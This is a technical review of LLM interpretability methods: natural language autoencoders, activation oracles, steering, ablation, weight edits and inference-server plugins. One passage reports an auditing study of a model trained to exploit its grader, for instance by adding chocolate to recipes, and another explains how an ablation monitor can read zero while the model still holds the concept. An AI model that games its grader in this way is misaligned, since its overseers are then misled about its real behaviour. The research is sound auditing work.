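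In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatic labels and the J-lens readout of the vector each one adds. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore a reasonable first try for someone with no labelled examples, but someone who can collect 72 formal and 72 casual replies will probably do better with a probe.

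One neuron can serve as a gauge during a chat, but too many are active for anyone to read them all. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. If Qwen3.8-27B resembled the largest Gemma, some 3,700 neurons per layer would matter for each token.

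### Natural language autoencoders

Probes, SAEs and neurons all return numbers, which show no more about how concepts fit together than a lens's word list does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary sentences. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

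1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the program replaces its embedding with the activation h, scaled to a fixed size. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, receives only that text and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. The squared distance |h − ĥ|² measures how much the text failed to convey.

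Both models are trained to reduce this distance, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. To prevent that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style.

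The reported score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone brought it to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

One example is a couplet whose first line ends with a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the NLA text described humorous verse with an upcoming rhyme on "rabbit". A lens might have listed "rabbit" there, but it would not have shown the word's role in the joke. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had captured something the model was using.

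In a larger test, an AI agent used different tools to investigate a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying idea of exploiting the grader. The NLA text connected the chocolate to known biases in grading systems, and agents given this text could find the cause of the behavior without seeing any training data.

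In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B when an old book was written, what an essay writer's native language was and how old a blogger was. Under almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model is a better choice for a user who only wants to date the book.

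### How much of a description is invented?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the text from Anthropic's four downloadable open-model NLAs into single claims and had a language model check each against the source passage.

| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the source answered correctly |
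|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The right-hand column comes from a second test, in which a language model answered multiple-choice questions about the source's topic, sentiment, tense and other properties using only the NLA text. The same descriptions are therefore informative but mostly unsupported. For example, one source passage identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three different names, all wrong.

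The left-hand column probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the source passage stops before the model's next words, so a correct guess about them would count as unsupported. That does not explain the three wrong names for one man, which are errors.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training signal allows this. Good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out the activation, and a false description can do that too. An invented name still tells the reconstructor that a real name is due at this point. Lek and colleagues add that the signal can also fail to reward a true statement. For vectors of length 1, the best average error the reconstructor can reach after reading a text z is

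2 − 2 · |μ(z)|

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The mean is zero and the error is 2. A text that correctly narrows this down to "left or right" still leaves a mean of zero, so it earns nothing.

Evidence is mixed on whether more training makes NLA descriptions worse. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the text to help remove noise from an activation, so that "left or right" does earn a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8 per cent of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported, compared with 77.8 per cent for an ordinary NLA they trained. Bazzani and Mossing had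 a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the NLA, read its descriptions for themes and distrust names, dates and quotations, which is a sensible approach for now. In their tests, broad claims about the text were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. For example, if the descriptions of ten tokens in a row mention gloomy weather and one of them adds a storm in Lisbon in 1987, the activations very likely encode gloomy weather, but the city and year shouldn't be trusted.

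### Running a verbalizer at home

Anthropic's open NLAs each cover one layer. The smallest covers layer 20 and explains 75 per cent of the variance, according to kitft's page *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The Gemma-3-27B pair in kitft's *NLA Models* collection has a verbalizer of 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 19 billion. Reading activations requires only the verbalizer, but that takes about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, on top of what the chat model uses. Neuronpedia has published versions at one byte per parameter, which halves this. It also hosts two of the NLAs online, but using them means sending text to someone else's server.

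Hobbyists have filled some gaps. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, covers layer 42 of that model and explains about 78 per cent of the variance. *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, by anicka, covers all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B with a single adapter, a small file of changes to the original weights. An adapter could in principle share those weights with the chat model, which would save the memory needed for a second copy.

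Time is the larger obstacle. Anthropic's NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 100-token reply means generating 50,000 tokens, which takes about 42 minutes at 20 tokens a second. In practice, a user picks a few positions, perhaps the last token of the question and the marker that opens the reply. Most people can't train a new NLA, because reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B version took 1.5 days on 16 H100 cards. That is 576 card-hours, nearly twice what the J-lens for the 950-billion-parameter Inkling model needed.

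### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?", instead of writing a free description. It is trained on activations paired with questions whose answers are already known, for instance because an instruction earlier in the text revealed them. An oracle suits a user who knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer, so a free description that mentions sadness unprompted is better evidence than an oracle's yes to "Is the writer sad?" When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles, simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction, and the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. Their basic training recipe probably made both problems worse.

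### Needs and costs on a local machine

The costs below assume a chat model of the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Method | Needs | Returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | About 150 labelled texts, run once through the model | One score per token for one property | About 10 kilobytes per layer; negligible computation |
| SAE | A ready-made dictionary for the exact model and layer | Strengths of active features, with automatic labels | About 0.33 gigabytes per layer for 16,000 features; 0.3% more computation |
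| Single neuron | A search for a suitable neuron, but no training | One number per token | Almost nothing, since the model already computes it |
| NLA verbalizer | A verbalizer trained for the model and layer | A paragraph per activation, with many invented details | 27 to 54 gigabytes, less with an adapter; about 500 generated tokens per activation |
| Activation oracle | An oracle trained for the model, and a question | An answer per activation, sensitive to wording | Similar memory; fewer tokens if the answer is short |

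## How does changing an activation differ from reading it?

Lenses, probes, SAEs and verbalizers work on a copy of h, and the model continues computing with the original. An intervention replaces h with a changed vector h′, which the later layers then use. Reading and intervening support different conclusions, although they share much of their mathematics. For example, a user can add a probe's direction to the residual stream or remove the J-lens direction for "rain" from it.

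### The operations

Most steering is plain addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of v and h. If v has length 1, α = 5 is a large change to an h of length 10 and a tiny one to an h of length 500. The residual stream usually grows through the layers, so the same αv is a smaller share of h in a late layer than in an early one.

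A large α can make h′ much longer than the vectors the later layers normally receive. Some programs therefore rescale the result to the original length:

h′ = (h + αv) · |h| / |h + αv|

Rescaling h′ to its usual length preserves how much later layers can change its direction. Without rescaling, if h′ is twice its usual length, an addition of the usual size turns it only about half as far. The next block gets the same input either way, because normalisation removes any difference in length.

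Ablation takes something out. For a direction u of length 1, ablation by projection is

h′ = h − (u · h)u

which leaves no component along u. Zero can be an odd value, though. If u · h is around 40 in almost any text, a vector with 0 there is as unusual as one with 80, and the model may go wrong for that reason alone. Mean ablation instead sets the component to its average r over ordinary text:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + ru

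SAE steering changes the strength of one feature. The program encodes h, finds that feature i has strength fᵢ, and moves it to a chosen value a along the feature's direction dᵢ:

h′ = h + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ

The amount added now depends on the token. If the target is 8, the program adds 5 at a token where the feature is already at 3, and 8 where it is at 0. This formula also keeps the part of h that the SAE doesn't capture, which would be lost if the program replaced h with the SAE's reconstruction.

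The swap comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It exchanges one concept for another, using the J-lens directions v₁ and v₂ of two words as the columns of a matrix V:

c = V†h, where V† = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, and c holds the amounts of v₁ and v₂ in h. σ exchanges the two amounts, and α is 1 for an ordinary swap. The part of h outside the plane of v₁ and v₂ does not change.

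### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a model keeps three numbers per token, and for one token the activation is h = (4, 4, 2), which has length 6. The direction for "rain" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for "snow" is (1, 0, 0). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The scores below are inner products with these two directions.

| Operation | h′ | Length | Rain score | Snow score |
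|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 2) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Add 5 × rain | (7, 8, 2) | 10.8 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Add 5 × rain, then rescale | (3.88, 4.44, 1.11) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Ablate rain by projection | (0.64, −0.48, 2) | 2.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Set rain to an average of 1 | (1.24, 0.32, 2) | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Swap rain and snow | (5.6, 0.8, 2) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Adding the rain direction also raised the snow score by 3, and ablating it removed most of the snow score. Any intervention along one direction also changes the scores for every direction that overlaps with it. Rescaling also cut the third number from 2 to 1.11, although that number has nothing to do with rain or snow.

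The swap needs the pseudoinverse because the rain and snow directions overlap. The activation h is 5 × rain + 1 × snow + (0, 0, 2), so c = (5, 1). The scores of 5.6 and 4 make the amounts look nearly equal because most of the snow score comes from the rain. The swap exchanges the amounts in c to get 1 × rain + 5 × snow, or (5.6, 0.8, 0), then adds back the remainder (0, 0, 2) unchanged. With α = 2 the amounts become −3 and 9, so a double-strength swap goes past an exchange and leaves a negative amount of rain.

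Overlap also complicates ablating two concepts. If the program removes rain and then snow, the second step changes the rain score from zero to −0.38, and the result is (0, −0.48, 2). To remove both, the program has to subtract VV†h, the part of h that lies in the plane spanned by the two directions, which leaves (0, 0, 2).

### Making a steering vector

A steering vector usually comes from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same fifty questions with an instruction to answer cheerfully in one set and gloomily in the other. The vector is the mean activation for the cheerful set minus the mean for the gloomy set, calculated as for a probe.

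A second recipe takes the difference within each pair of prompts and finds the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. If the program first centres the differences by subtracting their average, the result can be quite unlike the difference of means. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), the part that both differences share. Centring removes this part and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean. The two recipes agree when the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show the contrast, as with (2, 0) and (6, 0). A principal component also has no natural sign, so the user has to test whether adding it makes the model more cheerful or less.

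The choice of text matters as well. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets such as mentioning coffee, sounding happy or using many emoji. A language model judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable. For each source of activations, they searched over layers and strengths and reported the best result, so a first attempt may not match their scores.

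The last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour worked best of the common sources, succeeding 47.6 per cent of the time on average. Averaging over finished answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the activation just before an emoji-filled answer encodes the model's preparation to write one, whereas the activation afterwards mostly encodes that one has appeared.

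Prompts that stopped mid-sentence worked even better. One such prompt, for dogs, gave the instruction and some examples, then ended with an unfinished reply, "I feel less stressed with my". The activation at that point also encodes the question and the unfinished reply, so Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same ending without the instruction and examples. They call this tail subtraction, and it gave cleaner and more stable vectors.

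A formality probe built from finished replies may therefore detect formality well and still be a poor way to make the model write formally.

A J-lens already has a direction for every token, so it can provide steering vectors without contrasting prompts. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used a MacBook to build vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few related tokens. The vectors worked well for simple behaviour, such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for behaviour that a few words can't describe.

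### Steering and editing the weights

Adding the same αv at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant vector b that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. Call x the numbers inside a feed-forward block and W the matrix that turns them into the block's output. With a bias, the block adds W · x + b to h, and

h + W · x + (b + αv) = (h + W · x + b) + αv

So adding αv to b once, in the model file, gives the same output as steering after that layer at every token. The two methods differ only if the steering program skips some tokens. Ye and colleagues, for example, steered only while the model was generating, not while it was processing the prompt.

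Many current models have no bias there to edit, but training can produce the equivalent of one. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself when it reasons. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its thinking on only 1 or 2 of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. Syed trained between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights, and accuracy rose from 15.4 per cent to between 39.0 and 45.5 per cent. The changes were concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers, whose value is almost the same at every token. If a channel always holds about 10, adding δ to a weight that multiplies it adds about 10δ to the result at every token, as a bias would. To check this, Syed left the weights unchanged and added three fixed vectors to the residual stream, and the accuracy matched that of an edit confined to those channels.

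A better-known edit of the same model works differently. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve the model's mathematics by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights, without any training. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The edit repaired a fault more than it added ability. As the news site Novaknown points out in *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44 to 52 per cent with its thinking mode switched off.

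Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the arithmetic of the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each a piece of sound reasoning and a version that loops, and took the normalised difference of means as a loop direction u. Each column w of W is the vector that one neuron adds. In 64 columns of each of two layers, Astra made the change

w → w − 6(u · w)u

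A factor of 1 would ablate the column, so it would add nothing along u. With a factor of 6, a column that used to add 2 units along u adds −10. On practice problems, ablating every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, and the final edit reached 55 per cent. The same kind of edit along a random direction reached 12.5 per cent, so the gain depended on the choice of direction.

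The edit always pushes along u, by an amount that depends on x. If the edited columns would have added 2 units along u at a looping token and 0.1 at an ordinary one, they now add −10 and −0.5. A constant vector would have moved both tokens by the same amount. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies Astra's edit as steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The paper argues that the edit is a clever use of known steering techniques rather than a new way of programming models.

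Not every weight edit has such a simple counterpart. To a matrix W that acts on h, changing h by δ makes the same difference as changing W by ΔW only if

W · δ = ΔW · h

The right-hand side changes with h, so a constant δ can match the edit at one token but generally not at every token. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a similar match for small changes to a whole feed-forward block in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They then trained steering that depends on h, and came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. That result is for trained functions of h, which can do much more than a vector computed from fifty pairs of prompts.

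The effect of a change also depends on which part of the model it alters. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified form of attention, that a rank-one update, the smallest kind, to the value or output matrices always moves the residual stream along one fixed direction. A rank-one update to the query or key matrices changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so the direction of the shift varies with the text. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that weight edits made by subtracting one fine-tuned model's changes from another's often carry over to new situations better than activation steering.

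For a home user, the choice between an edited model and a steering vector is mostly practical. An edited model is an ordinary file that an unmodified server can run. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows recordings of the original Qwen model and Astra's version answering the same prompts in llama.cpp. A steering vector needs a server that can apply it, but the user can change its strength between messages.

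### What an intervention does to the rest of the answer

Reading activations doesn't affect the answer. With the same random seed and the same arithmetic, the server produces the same text with ten lenses attached as with none, but it takes longer.

Changing an activation affects later layers and tokens. Suppose a program changes h only at layer 30 for the token "morning". Layers 31 to 64 then compute from h′, so the keys and values they store for "morning" change, which affects every later token that attends to it. If the model then writes "Golden" instead of "Grey", that word influences all the text after it. Switching the steering off halfway through a reply therefore doesn't restore the original conversation. The altered entries stay in the KV cache, and even after the server clears the cache, the front-end sends the steered reply back as part of the history.

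Changing an activation can test whether the model uses the information in it. A probe that separates formal from casual replies shows that formality can be worked out from h, but not that the model uses that information to choose its next word. Adding a vector tests whether more of a direction is enough to change the output, and ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. A swap is often more convincing than either, because researchers can predict the particular new answer it should produce. For example, many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying that a spider has eight legs, but few would make it say six.

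### What happened when researchers swapped concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". As in the Gemma example, "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

In another example, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The readout at the start of the second line showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned word to choose earlier ones.

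They then ran the test on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, using a random replacement from the same category each time. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such swaps might instead insert the answer directly, if the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8" and the "ant" direction some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, layer by layer. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model probably uses "spider" to work out the number.

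A further experiment tested whether one swap works for several questions. After a swap of "France" for "China", the model answered three different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the ordinary swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and the double-strength swap in 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, which makes sense because a swap can only move what is present along that direction. When a swap fails, the model may therefore still be using the concept but representing it along another direction.

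The effect of an added vector also depends on what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have implanted a thought, then added the J-lens direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't write "lightning" until the part of its reply where it reported the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials.

All these numbers come from Claude models, so the rates may be different on an open-weight model.

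### Readable but unused

The same research provides the clearest case against treating a readout as a cause. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, followed by one of several tasks. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
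| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language almost always matched the swapped-in language, but the swap hardly changed how the model continued the passage or detected the inserted sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks. A user who saw it while the model continued the passage might conclude that it caused the text to come out in Spanish, but that would be wrong for that direction at those tokens. *J-Space* interprets the results to mean that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reports and flexible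 reasoning.

But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still use the passage's unchanged tokens when it continued the text. The experiment rules out one way the model could have produced the Spanish continuation but doesn't show how it did.

A related experiment did apply the swap at every position, and found the opposite problem, that a model can use information the lens doesn't show. The text was broken into lines of roughly equal width. When the model simply continued it, the new lines broke in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F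 to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

### Effective but not the usual route

We also can't infer from a steering effect that the model normally uses that direction. Adding a vector can make the model's output cheerful even if the model doesn't use that direction when it produces cheerful text without steering.

A vector can work indirectly, by causing a later layer to compute the concept along another direction. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for the unstated intermediate concepts from differences of means, without the J-lens. They split each one into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping along the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

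Most of that 28 per cent success rate came from later layers writing the concept back along the J-lens directions, rather than from a second, weaker route to the answer. Repeating the swap along the remainder while holding the concept's J-lens components at their values from an undisturbed run prevented this, and success fell to 6 per cent.

The split also shows that only a small part of a readable direction may matter for a given purpose. In a separate test, the researchers built a vector for each concept from prompts of the form "Tell me about" that concept. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the typical vector's variance lay in the J-lens part. The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it. A swap along the J-lens part brought the new item into the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the vector at the same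 strength. Swapping the J-lens directions themselves succeeded in 88 per cent. A probe could use the whole vector to recognise the concept, although most of the vector has almost no effect on what the model says.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more extreme example. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. If a vector's direction always stood for one concept and its length for the intensity of that concept, neither result should be possible. Hewitt deliberately trained these vectors to behave strangely, so a vector made from the difference in mean activations between cheerful and gloomy prompts will probably behave better. Still, success at one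 strength doesn't show what a vector will do at another, let alone that it is the model's own representation of anything.

### What ablation removes

Ablating a single concept tests only that concept, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing most of what the J-lens could show. At each token, over a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the 10 strongest J-lens directions. They excluded directions for any word among the 10 most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because removing those might simply have stopped the model from saying the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers, and a further run removed random directions for comparison.

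Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to close to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text. The quality of translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the missing activations.

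These results are consistent with the swap experiments, and they show that a fluent reply is poor evidence that an ablation did no harm. The ablated model still wrote plausible text, but in ordinary documents it tended to miss specific inferences, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name, and write a more generic continuation instead.

Changing an activation can also have a broader effect than expected. In another test, a lighter ablation made the model's accounts of its own processing sound more mechanical. It also made descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a friend they hadn't heard from in years, read more like a log of events. Without testing those descriptions too, the ablation could easily have seemed to affect only how the model described itself.

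### Checking an ablation with the same direction

Someone who ablates "rain" in a chat will naturally look at the rain monitor to see whether it worked. If the monitor uses the same direction u at the same layer, the score is

u · h′ = u · h − (u · h)(u · u) = 0

because u has length 1. The result is zero for every token in every conversation, whatever the model still encodes about rain. It confirms that the program did the subtraction, and nothing more. The same is true of a J-lens score if the program has ablated the J-lens direction for that word. A monitor that first subtracts an average activation μ won't show exactly zero, but its score before division by length is −μ · u at every token, which is just as uninformative. Addition has the same problem, since adding αu raises the monitor's score by exactly α even if the model's behaviour doesn't change at all.

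In the three-number example, ablating rain left h′ = (0.64, −0.48, 2). If the third number encoded umbrellas, a model could still infer wet weather from it, even with the rain monitor at zero. A monitor at a later layer is more informative, because attention can bring "rain" back from tokens that the program didn't change, and later blocks can recompute it from related concepts. If the score rises again there, the ablation was incomplete, but a low score is weaker evidence that it worked, since the model may be using a direction that the monitor doesn't cover. The user therefore still has to test the model's behavior, for example by asking it whether to take an umbrella.

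## How are these tools attached to a running inference server?

Most open-weight models can run in PyTorch, a Python library with a standard way to attach a reading tool or an intervention. The programmer registers a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen layer finishes. The function receives the layer's output h and can copy it or return h + αv in its place. In a research notebook with one prompt, this takes a few lines of code. Servers such as vLLM run much faster than a notebook because they reorganise the computation, but this reorganisation interferes with hooks.

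### Why fast servers make hooks hard

A hook on a server may receive several conversations at once. To keep the graphics card busy, vLLM processes tokens from all current requests together, in a mix that changes at every step. For example, if Ana sends a five-token message while the server is generating replies to Ben and Carla, one token each, every layer works on a single matrix with seven rows, one per token. If a hook adds a cheerful vector to the whole matrix, all three replies become more cheerful. A single user can also run into this by using two chat windows at the same time.

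The hook may also not run at all. A graphics card works through many small programs, called kernels, and launching each one from Python takes time. vLLM therefore records the sequence of launches once, as a CUDA graph (CUDA is Nvidia's programming system for its cards), and replays it at every step. The replay doesn't execute the model's Python code, so an ordinary hook never fires. A server can instead run in "eager" mode, where Python launches every kernel, but this is slow. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured the delay from steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The average wait between tokens rose by 154 per cent with NNsight and 443 per cent with TransformerLens, two research libraries that ran in eager mode, and by 1.2 per cent with the paper's own system, which puts the steering into the recording. But adding or removing a recorded tool normally requires a restart,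 which took 28 seconds for this model and about a minute for a 32-billion-parameter one, mostly to record the graphs again.

A model too large for one card has to be split across several. In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the cards add up their partial results after each block, so every card ends up with the same complete residual stream. A tool can copy it from any one card, but has to add a steering vector on all of them, or the copies will no longer match. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds whole layers, so the residual stream at layer 20 exists only on the card that runs that layer.

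Some values never reach the memory where a hook could copy them. FlashAttention, the usual way to compute attention on these servers, processes tokens in small tiles and never stores the full table of how strongly each token attends to every other. A tool that needs this table must recompute it, which reduced throughput by about 20 per cent in Blum and colleagues' test. Their modified version of FlashAttention keeps only the larger scores and reduced throughput by about 5 per cent.

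Copying activations also takes time. For Qwen3.8-27B, one vector per layer takes up 655 kilobytes per token. Generating 20 tokens a second produces only 13 megabytes a second, but processing a 2,000-token prompt produces 1.3 gigabytes at once, and a simple hook makes the model wait until each copy has arrived in main memory. Yu and colleagues avoid the wait by copying into a reserved area of graphics memory, which a background thread empties. With seven capture points per layer, this slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 34 to 60 per cent for PyTorch hooks. If the reserved area fills up, the server can either wait or skip capturing some requests, depending on the user's choice.

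By comparison, the arithmetic of steering takes almost no time. Even adding a vector at all 64 layers takes roughly a hundred-thousandth as much computation as running the model. When steering slows a server noticeably, it is usually because of how the tool interrupts the server.

### vLLM-Lens

vLLM accepts plugins, packages that change its behaviour without edits to its own code. *vLLM-lens*, a plugin that Alan Cooney developed and released through the UK government's code repository, registers itself with vLLM when the user installs it. It then handles a request as follows:

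1. The request includes an extra field that either lists the layers to copy or supplies a steering vector with its layers, strength and, optionally, token positions. The plugin reads this field before generation starts, sets up its hooks if they aren't there yet, and sends the vector to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per card.
2. At each step, the hook checks vLLM's own record of which rows belong to which request. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the boundaries are 0, 5, 6 and 7. If only Ben has asked for steering, the hook adds αv to row 5 (counting from zero) and leaves the other six rows alone.
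3. If a request asked for activations, the hook copies its rows to main memory and compresses them without loss.
4. When the reply is finished, the plugin collects the copied activations and attaches them to the response. It first removes any surplus, because vLLM often computes slightly past the point where a reply ends.

The server can therefore steer one conversation while only reading another, and a user can change the steering strength with every message. The main limitation is that the plugin works only on the residual stream. To read activations inside a feed-forward block, such as a single neuron's, a user has to edit the plugin's code.

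The vLLM-Lens developers measured how long each tool took to generate 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older open model, while copying one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM running without copying activations. The developers had tuned the plugin on the same cluster they used for the test, and they noted that a new version of NNsight was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on a single card. The plugin also works across several machines, and on four it ran three probes over 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters.

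### vLLM Hook

IBM's vLLM Hook plugin has two modes. Passive mode saves selected internal values without changing the answer, while active mode changes those values. A configuration file written for a particular model and purpose specifies the layers, the token positions and, for steering, the vector and its strength. A request can override the steering settings.

The first version, from March 2026, used ordinary Python hooks, and its measured slowdown depended heavily on how much it copied. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, reported that a task took 1.060 seconds without monitoring, 1.072 seconds with a monitor that reads selected attention patterns, and 1.153 seconds when a language model checked the text instead. Steering increased the time for another task from 2.67 to 2.71 seconds, while the same steering on Hugging Face Transformers took 25.1 seconds. Yu and colleagues, who built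 a competing tool, had the plugin copy every layer at every step. Even at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as on plain vLLM, and later tokens took 5 to 8 times as long.

These results are compatible because a formality probe reads one layer and needs little data, whereas a J-lens grid over all 64 layers needs the kind of copying that Yu and colleagues tested. Much of the slowdown occurred because the plugin waited for each copy and its hooks prevented vLLM from replaying its recorded graphs.

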